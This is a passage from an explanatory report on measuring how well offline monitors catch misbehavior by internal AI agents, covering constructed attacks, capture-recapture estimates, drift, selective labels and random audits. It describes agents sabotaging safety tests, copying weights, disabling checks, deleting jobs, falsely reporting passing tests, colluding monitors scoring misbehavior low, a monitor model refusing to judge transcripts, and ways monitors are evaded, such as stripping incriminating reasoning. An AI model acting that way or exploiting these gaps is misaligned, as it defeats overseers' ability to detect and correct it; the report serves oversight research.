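The estimated miss rate depends heavily on how the developer makes the test attacks. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Davies, 2026) tested a monitor based on GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had previously used in production. The monitor missed between 0.5% and 20.8% of attacks produced by reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, depending on how far the researchers had optimized the attacks. With the best version of each attack method, the share missed ranged from 6.4% for optimized prompts to 23.0% for edited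 transcripts. The researchers had developed all the attacks against other monitors, so a model that had learned this monitor's weaknesses might evade it more often.

Suppose a monitor flags 15 real cases in a week. If it misses a share m of all cases, the number missed is 15 × m/(1 − m). Across this range of miss rates, the estimate for the same monitor runs from almost no missed cases, at 0.5%, to four or five, at 23%.

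Constructed attacks can bias the estimate in either direction. A common way to make one is to tell a model to carry out a secret side task and hide that instruction from the monitor. Davies notes that the model may still mention a "side task" in its reasoning, which can affect the monitor's judgment. No real saboteur would write that, so a monitor that learned to look for it would seem more sensitive than it is. But heavily optimized attacks may be harder to catch than anything current agents do on their own.

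A developer could accept the second kind of error on purpose. If its attacks are at least as hard to detect as real misbehavior, the measured miss rate is an upper limit on the real one. But the developer would have to show that the attacks are that hard to detect across all the ways an agent might misbehave, which Davies regards as an open problem. The UK government's AI Security Institute's summary of the work, *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), also warns that a low miss rate can give false confidence.

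### Known incidents and people's reports

Real incidents avoid the problem of realism but bring back verification bias. If the monitor's own flag led reviewers to an incident, the developer can't use that incident to measure sensitivity. Only incidents discovered some other way are a fair test, as when Anthropic's staff noticed that an agent had deleted their computing jobs. Such incidents tend to be easy to notice, while subtler misbehavior, such as slightly weakening a safety test, may go undiscovered.

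Reports from employees have the same weakness, so GovAI gives little weight to OpenAI's finding that its monitor flagged every case its employees had reported. Suppose eight of the 20 cases are obvious and 12 are well hidden. The monitor flags all eight obvious cases and two hidden ones, and employees report five of the obvious ones. The monitor has then flagged every reported case, although it has caught only 10 of the 20 cases.

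Users' reactions can also reveal missed misbehavior. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes using reasoning models to find unknown kinds of misbehavior from how users respond. No one has to guess in advance what the misbehavior will look like. But users can respond only to what they notice, so someone who believes an agent's false claim that all the tests passed may thank it.

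### Comparing two monitors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and checking how many fish in a second catch have marks. This is called capture-recapture. A developer can do the same with two monitors. If reviewers confirm n₁ cases from the first monitor's list and n₂ from the second's, and m cases are on both lists, the estimated total is

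n₁ × n₂ / m.

This method treats the second monitor's cases as a sample of all cases, so the first monitor should have caught the same share of them as of the total. Suppose the first monitor's list has 12 confirmed cases, the second's has 10, and 8 are on both. The first monitor caught 8 of the second's 10, so its sensitivity is about 80% and the estimated total is 12/0.8 = 15. The two lists contain 14 different cases, so both monitors seem to have missed only one.

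This works only if catching a case with one monitor doesn't change the chance of catching it with the other. Suppose the real total is 20, because five cases contain sabotage that neither monitor can recognize. The counts above are what we would expect from the other 15, so the estimate is still 15. The developer would conclude that it had missed one case when it had missed six.

Monitors that specialize cause the opposite error, an overestimate. If one reads only actions and the other only reasoning, each might find ten of the 20 cases, with just two in common. The formula then gives 10 × 10/2 = 50, although the combined lists miss only two cases. More often, monitors probably miss the same cases, so a developer should treat the estimate as a likely minimum.

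Human reviewers can also make the two lists dependent. If a certain kind of sabotage looks harmless to all of them, they will confirm it on neither list, and the overlap among confirmed cases will be misleadingly large. The estimate is also unstable when there are few cases. With one fewer case on both lists, the estimate rises from 15 to 17, and the number of apparently missed cases rises from one to two. Reviewing a second monitor's list also leaves fewer review slots for the first monitor's.

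### What counts as a miss?

All these estimates require someone to decide which transcripts contain misbehavior. That is especially difficult when the definition includes intent.

An agent might write a test for a dangerous ability and set the time limit so short that any model would fail. If the agent writes in its reasoning that a short limit will keep the new model below the danger threshold, this is clearly sabotage. Without that sentence, the same test could have come from a careless but honest agent.

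This is a problem for anyone who tests a monitor by attacking it. The easiest way to lower the suspicion score is to remove the incriminating reasoning, which also removes the evidence of intentional misbehavior. Suppose researchers make 100 such attacks and the monitor flags 60. Of the 40 it doesn't flag, people judge 10 to be clear sabotage and 30 to be ambiguous. The miss rate is 40% if the ambiguous ones count as misses and 14% (10 of 70) if the researchers leave them out.

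A definition based on outcomes is easier to apply. Researchers don't need to know why an agent acted to check whether it copied a model's weights, switched off a safety check or changed a test result. They can therefore search for attacks that certainly cause the harm and still get past the monitor. The disadvantage is that this definition includes accidents and excludes failed attempts at sabotage. That is acceptable for many safety purposes, since a developer also wants to know about an accidental leak of model weights.

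Intent is harder to judge, so reviewers could record both what the agent did in each transcript and how strong the evidence is that it meant to. The developer can then report one miss rate for cases with clear evidence of intent and another for all cases. Rerunning the agent may provide more evidence. If it sets too short a time limit in 40 of 50 reruns of a test for dangerous abilities, but in only 2 of 50 reruns of an ordinary test, carelessness is unlikely to explain the difference.

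### What outsiders can check

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* concludes that outsiders can't judge how well the monitoring at OpenAI or Anthropic works. As far as GovAI knows, no other company has published anything about its offline monitoring. The paper objects to OpenAI's comparison with employees' reports. It also criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag constructed attacks but not how often those attacks reach a human reviewer. These rates can differ because a later filter can discard a transcript that the first monitor correctly flagged.

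GovAI makes five recommendations. Companies should report:

1. the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment;
2. the share of constructed attacks that their pipeline sends to human reviewers;
3. the share of those that the reviewers escalate;
4. the time between an attack and its detection.

The fifth is to make the constructed attacks resemble those a real misaligned model might carry out, since otherwise the second and third figures are of little use.

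The first three figures correspond to c, s and q in the formula for the share of misbehavior that a company catches. If a company's first monitor flags 90% of constructed attacks, later filters keep 70% of those, reviewers escalate 80% of what reaches them, and the monitors cover 75% of the traffic, the company catches about 38% of misbehavior. Reporting only the 90% would be badly misleading. Even all four figures together don't show whether the attacks are realistic enough, and Davies's results show that the choice of attacks can greatly change the measured miss rate.

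Published figures would also still come from the companies. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a commitment that leading AI companies made in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Apollo wants these evaluators to confirm or refute specific safety claims. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that such assessments cover how companies monitor their internal agents, run continuously and produce detailed public reports at least quarterly.

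*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, November 2026) proposes six claims about monitoring for embedded evaluators to test. These include that monitors cover every internal use of the company's models, and that they would detect a rogue internal deployment, in which a model runs inside the company but outside its control. Another is that the monitors themselves are trusted. Trust is a reasonable concern because developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and a misaligned monitor could deliberately give misbehavior low scores.

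Coverage is the easiest of these claims to test, because evaluators with access to the company's systems can compare all runs with those that were scored. To test detection, they would have to rely on constructed attacks, past incidents or samples, all of which bring biases. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that developers must be able to make an even stronger claim with confidence, namely that no model ever attempted subversion during internal deployment. No feasible sample could establish that by itself.

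Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a small first trial, in which six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. One of their four questions is whether subversion occurs during internal deployment. If they read 200 random transcripts a week for 17 weeks and found nothing, then by the rule of three the rate could still be almost 900 cases per million transcripts. They could learn more about the monitors by sending their own attacks through the pipeline and checking which stage dropped each one. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so if the report finds no subversion, readers should be able to learn which traffic the evaluators could not examine.

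## How does drift damage a ranking, and how can it be noticed?

Even a careful estimate of what a monitor misses goes out of date, because the traffic, the misbehavior and the monitor all change. Engineers call a change drift when it alters how the scores behave. Some drift leaves the ranking as good as it was, but some ruins it without changing the number of transcripts queued for review.

### Changes in the traffic and the misbehavior

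Suppose in a normal week the top 200 of the developer's million transcripts include 10 of the 20 misbehaving ones, and the 200th transcript scores 0.95. Reviewers could read the top 200 every week, or everything that scores at least 0.95. In a normal week, both rules select the same transcripts. The table shows what happens after three changes, assuming cases are spread evenly among the transcripts above the cut-off.

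| Week | Transcripts scoring at least 0.95 | Misbehaving ones among them | Cases in the top 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Misbehavior becomes ten times as common | 290 | 100 | 69 |
| A new team's harmless work looks suspicious | 1,200 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Half of the misbehavior takes a form the monitor doesn't recognize | 195 | 5 | 5 |

A rise in the base rate doesn't change the order, as the base-rate correction implies. Precision in the top 200 rises from 5% to 34%, but with the same number of slots, reviewers catch only 34% of the misbehavior instead of 50%, so the developer needs more reviewers rather than a new monitor.

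A change in harmless traffic is easy to overlook under the top-200 rule. Suppose a new team tests models for deception, and 1,000 of its harmless transcripts score at least 0.95 each week. Reviewers would notice this with a fixed cut-off, because the queue would grow to six times what they can handle. Under the top-200 rule, they read as many transcripts as before but find fewer than two cases a week, and their managers may conclude that misbehavior has become rarer.

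The fixed cut-off does worse than the top-200 rule when scores fall. If agents start to write shorter explanations and every score drops by 0.1, no transcript reaches the 0.95 cut-off, and the empty queue could be mistaken for a lack of misbehavior. The top-200 rule still gives the same list. A developer who uses the top-200 rule can also notice drift by recording the score of the 200th transcript each week. That score rises when harmless work that looks suspicious takes up more of the list, and falls when all scores drop.

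A new form of misbehavior disrupts the order itself when the monitor scores it like ordinary work. If half of the 20 cases take this form, reviewers find five cases instead of ten, just as they would if half of the misbehavior had stopped. If the new cases are in addition to the original 20, reviewers still find ten, and the queue looks the same as before. A monitored model may also change in ways that lower its transcripts' scores without making it safer.

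Monitors seem to depend a good deal on surface signs. In *PreAct-Bench*, they did worse when each step of an unethical plan looked less suspicious on its own. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested nine models on sessions where an assistant might give one customer another customer's data. A 20-line program caught all the blatant leaks, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. The models' accuracy averaged only 59%, where guessing gives 50%. When Xu told them to check whether each value was the right kind for its field, their accuracy rose to 84%. So once somebody has discovered a new form of misbehavior, a better prompt may be enough to repair the ranking, but it can't help if the transcript lacks the evidence. When the leaked value could just as easily have been the customer's own, the models still did no better than guessing.

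### Updates to the monitor

Replacing the monitor can change every score at once. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 models rate, on a scale of 1 to 10, the severity of failures in 2,904 coding transcripts. The transcripts were real sessions with failures inserted. In one, an agent assigned to fix a bug ran a full production pipeline and made changes to live data that were hard to reverse. In another, an agent saved a website token in a configuration file, although tokens of that type are publicly visible anyway.

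| Scored by | Live data changed | Public token saved |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's reference | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

With a cut-off of 5, updating the monitor from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 would send the live-data transcript to reviewers for the first time, although the agent had done nothing different. Switching from Sonnet 4.6 to GPT-5.5 midweek would be worse. If Sonnet 4.6 scored the live-data transcript on Monday and GPT-5.5 scored the token transcript on Friday, the trivial fault in the token transcript would rank far above the serious one in the live-data transcript.

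An update usually changes the order of transcripts less than it changes their scores. Across all the transcripts, the rankings by different Sonnet and Opus models had correlations of 0.88 to 0.93. That is reassuring about the list as a whole, but rankings that agree this closely can still put different transcripts in the top 0.02%. The reference scores are also not entirely independent of the models under test, because they came from a longer process that also used language models, although that process was given the inserted failure.

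Small edits to a prompt can also change how well a monitor performs. In a later test, Apollo Research removed parts of a monitoring prompt of about 281 lines and ran the shortened versions on 1,094 transcripts with three models. Performance fell most without the instructions on how to reason about a transcript, but it also fell clearly without the sample answer or the description of what each score means.

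The developer should therefore score every transcript in a batch with the same model and prompt. In the two-stage system described earlier, rescoring the roughly 20,000 transcripts that the probe flags costs about $2,000. Reviewers can also read the top of both the old and new monitors' lists for a few weeks to see which monitor finds more misbehavior. If the two top-200 lists share 150 transcripts, this adds only 50 reviews a week.

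### Results with longer transcripts and new models

In recent tests, monitors' performance has suffered most on longer transcripts. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind set their probes' cut-offs using short prompts, then tested the probes on prompts often over 900,000 tokens long.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Very long attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Very long harmless prompts flagged |
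|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns which tokens to weight most | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| The same, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Uses only the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |

The same change in prompt length made one probe flag almost nothing and another flag almost everything. Training on long prompts fixed the problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. No probe or language model in the study did best under every change.

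These are error rates at a fixed cut-off, so they don't show whether the probes also ranked long prompts badly. A probe that flags 82% of long harmless prompts might still give long attacks even higher scores. In that case, a separate queue for long transcripts would solve much of the problem.

*Classifier Context Rot* has the same limitation, because its monitors gave yes-or-no answers. It gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instructions similar to those Anthropic uses for offline monitoring. The models missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when the transcripts also contained 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. Reminding the models of their task throughout the transcript helped somewhat. Older benchmarks rarely include transcripts of more than 100,000 tokens, so they probably overstate how well monitors work on long agent runs.

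Some direct evidence shows that transcript length can disrupt a ranking. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, had seven Claude models score simulated bank-transfer tasks from 1 to 5. Beyond 30,000 tokens, the monitors sometimes gave harmless transcripts higher scores than malicious ones, and beyond 50,000 the average difference between the two was close to zero. The researchers then had one model list the relevant facts and another score only that list, which restored a difference of more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation. However, they wrote separate instructions for each kind, so the method may not help with unanticipated kinds.

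The same tests showed another problem with changing monitors. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge at least 80% of the transcripts about an agent splitting up a forbidden payment, apparently because it misclassified the question as a request to help with money laundering. If the developer's software records a refusal as the lowest score, some of the worst transcripts could end up at the bottom of the ranking, so transcripts without a score need their own queue.

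A new version of the monitored model can also change the results. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that misbehavior tends to be easier to detect when an agent writes a longer chain of thought. A version that solves the same tasks with less written reasoning could therefore be harder to monitor, even if it misbehaves no more often.

Probes have a further problem. Each model has its own activations, so a probe's good result on the model it was trained on may not carry over to another. *LEMON* (2026) tests a monitor for false statements and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) by training it on five models and applying it to a sixth, repeating this until each of the six has been left out of training. Developers who expect to replace their models often should ask for this kind of test.

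Some probes keep working when conditions change. *Legible Failures* (2026) trained probes to detect when a model mixes up details in its prompt, then tested them unchanged on prompts with new vocabulary, new distracting text or more interfering material. Under each change, the probes were better than the model's own confidence at detecting these errors on all six models tested. When two of the changes were combined, the probes kept their advantage on five of the six. But these were unintentional errors in short, artificial tasks, and they are much easier to detect than sabotage.

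### Retraining on reviewed transcripts

If the developer responds to drift by retraining the monitor on recent verdicts, the new monitor is trained only on transcripts that the old one ranked high. The developer's reviewers label 10,400 transcripts a year, all from the old monitor's top 0.02%.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases the defendant. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) links the problem to verification bias in medicine. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that if people always screen out a certain kind of case, the labeled data contains no examples of it, and a model can only extrapolate.

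Selective labels can reverse what a monitor learns. Suppose the old monitor gives high scores to transcripts where an agent uses a hacking tool.

| | All transcripts | Misbehaving | Reviewed transcripts | Misbehaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tool | 5,000 | 5, or 1 in 1,000 | 150 | 5, or 1 in 30 |
| No hacking tool | 995,000 | 15, or 1 in 66,000 | 50 | 5, or 1 in 10 |

Across all traffic, misbehavior is 66 times as common when an agent uses a hacking tool as when it doesn't. Among the reviewed transcripts, it is only a third as common, because a transcript without a hacking tool reaches the top 200 only if something else in it is very suspicious. A monitor trained only on the reviewed transcripts could learn to treat hacking tools as evidence against misbehavior.

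Banks have worked with labels like these for years. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, studied more than 75 million card transactions, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. They assumed that investigators can check 100 cards a day and that other labels arrive a week or more later, when cardholders dispute charges. The bank counts a charge as genuine if nobody disputes it for long enough.

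A classifier trained only on the investigators' labels was by far the worst at ranking all transactions, but its top 100 alerts were more precise than those of a classifier trained on all the labels together. This suggests that learning from reviewed cases can improve the top of a list in the short run, despite the danger in the hacking-tool example. Training one classifier on the investigators' labels and another on the delayed labels, then averaging their scores, also produced more precise alerts than training a single classifier on all the labels.

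They also tried a standard correction, which gives a reviewed case less weight the more likely it was to be reviewed. This made the alerts less precise because the transactions most likely to be fraudulent were also the most likely to be reviewed, so they got the least weight. This kind of weighting can't help with transcripts that have no chance of being reviewed.

An AI developer doesn't get the delayed labels that a bank gets when cardholders notice fraudulent charges, because nobody may ever complain about a safety test that an agent quietly weakened. If the developer treats unreviewed transcripts as harmless after a month, it trains the next monitor to treat the ten cases of misbehavior missed each week as harmless.

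The developer could safely add a small random sample of unreviewed transcripts to the monitor's training data and label them all harmless. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, added 1,000 random transactions a day to the training data and labeled them all genuine without checking. The precision of the top 100 alerts improved by 5.84%. In the developer's traffic, 1,000 random transcripts have only a 2% chance of including any misbehavior. Such a sample gives the monitor examples of ordinary harmless work, which would correct the mistake about hacking tools, but none of the misbehavior that the old monitor missed.

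Those have to come from other sources, such as employees' reports, random audits and incidents discovered through the damage they caused. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang et al.) found that more examples of familiar misbehavior are not a substitute.

### Why score distributions can miss a new failure

Comparing this week's scores with last week's requires no labels, so it can give an early warning of drift. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) says that fraud teams mostly notice drift only after their error rate rises, and proposes directly comparing transactions from different days.

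The method works for large changes, such as a new monitor that scores everything higher, but it is nearly useless for changes that affect few transcripts. A common test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, finds the largest difference between two weeks in the share of transcripts scoring above any given cut-off. With a million transcripts in each week, that difference has to exceed about 0.19 percentage points, or about 1,900 transcripts, to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

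Twenty cases of a new kind of sabotage can change the share of transcripts above any cut-off by at most 0.002 percentage points. The test would need about nine billion transcripts from each period to detect a difference that small. Even the new team's 1,000 suspicious-looking transcripts, which ruined the top-200 list, would change the share by only about 0.1 percentage points if the team's other work scored like everyone else's.

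Counting only the transcripts above 0.95 is much more sensitive. The usual count is 200, and chance moves it by about 14 from week to week, so a jump to 1,200 is obvious. Separate counts for each team would also show where the jump came from. But if half of the misbehavior takes a form that the monitor doesn't recognize, the count falls from 200 to 195, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

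### Rescoring known cases

After every update, the developer can run the monitor on a fixed set of known misbehaving and harmless transcripts. The developer should compare ranks rather than scores, because the new scores may be on a different scale. If the set has 50,000 harmless transcripts, a misbehaving transcript would rank in the top 0.02% only if no more than about ten harmless ones outscored it.

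This check is best at catching a bad update. It can also catch a monitor that isn't running, if the developer sends the known cases through the whole pipeline. Doing so would have revealed the fault that left Anthropic contractors' chats unchecked for eleven months, because a known case would have produced no flag.

However, a fixed set can't represent misbehavior that nobody has seen, and its harmless transcripts become outdated as people give agents new work. The set is also too small to detect moderate damage. If an update cuts a monitor's sensitivity from 80% to 60%, the monitor would be expected to catch three of five real cases instead of four. Constructed cases make the set larger, but engineers who adjust a prompt until it catches all of them may only have fitted the prompt to the set.

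Probes need an extra step when the monitored model changes. The developer has to run the new model over the old transcripts to get new activations. Even then, the old model wrote the text, and the new model may misbehave differently.

### Charting precision at 200

A control chart plots a measure over time, with limits that chance alone rarely crosses, usually three standard deviations from the average. The developer could chart the number of cases that reviewers confirm in each week's top 200. If they confirm ten a week on average and the cases are independent, the standard deviation is about 3.2 and the limits are 0.5 and 19.5. The chart would then signal a decline only in a week with no confirmed cases. Even if a new form of misbehavior cut the average to five, such a week would occur only about once every three years.

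Eight-week totals are much better at detecting a drop. The expected total is 80, with a lower limit of 53. If the average fell to five a week, the total would have about a 98% chance of being at or below that limit. However, waiting for the total would take two months, during which reviewers would miss about 40 cases they would have found before the drop.

The chart also doesn't show why a decline happened. In Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' charts, every classifier's precision peaked in February 2015, when the data had the most fraudulent cards, and was low in October 2014, when it had the fewest. They suggest dividing precision by the highest value possible that day, which removes much of this effect. But that requires the total number of frauds, which a bank learns after some days. An AI developer never learns the equivalent total. A fall in confirmed cases could therefore mean less misbehavior,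 more harmless work that looks suspicious, a new form of misbehavior or tired reviewers. The chart doesn't change if new misbehavior appears while the old cases remain.

### A standing random audit

A random audit sample can reveal misbehavior that never appears in the review queue, because it can include transcripts that the monitor ranks last. Carcillo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when drift occurs far from the cases people normally check, random sampling adapts to it better than methods that choose informative cases.

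Suppose the developer gives 20 of its 200 weekly review slots to random transcripts. If a new failure affects 1% of transcripts, the random sample will include an affected transcript after about five weeks on average. If the failure affects 20 transcripts in a million, the chance of including one in a year is 2%.

The audit uses reviews that would otherwise go to the last 20 places on the ranked list, which contain about one case a week at most. Even a small audit can worsen immediate results. When Carcillo and colleagues replaced 5 of 100 daily fraud checks with random ones, the alerts became significantly less precise over the 60 days of data. But their test rewarded finding fraud quickly and didn't measure whether random checks uncovered new kinds of fraud.

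Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect that investigators would ignore requests to check transactions that are probably genuine. Reviewers under pressure to find misbehavior may also want to skip randomly chosen transcripts, so managers should reserve slots for auditing them and not judge reviewers by how many cases they find in those slots.
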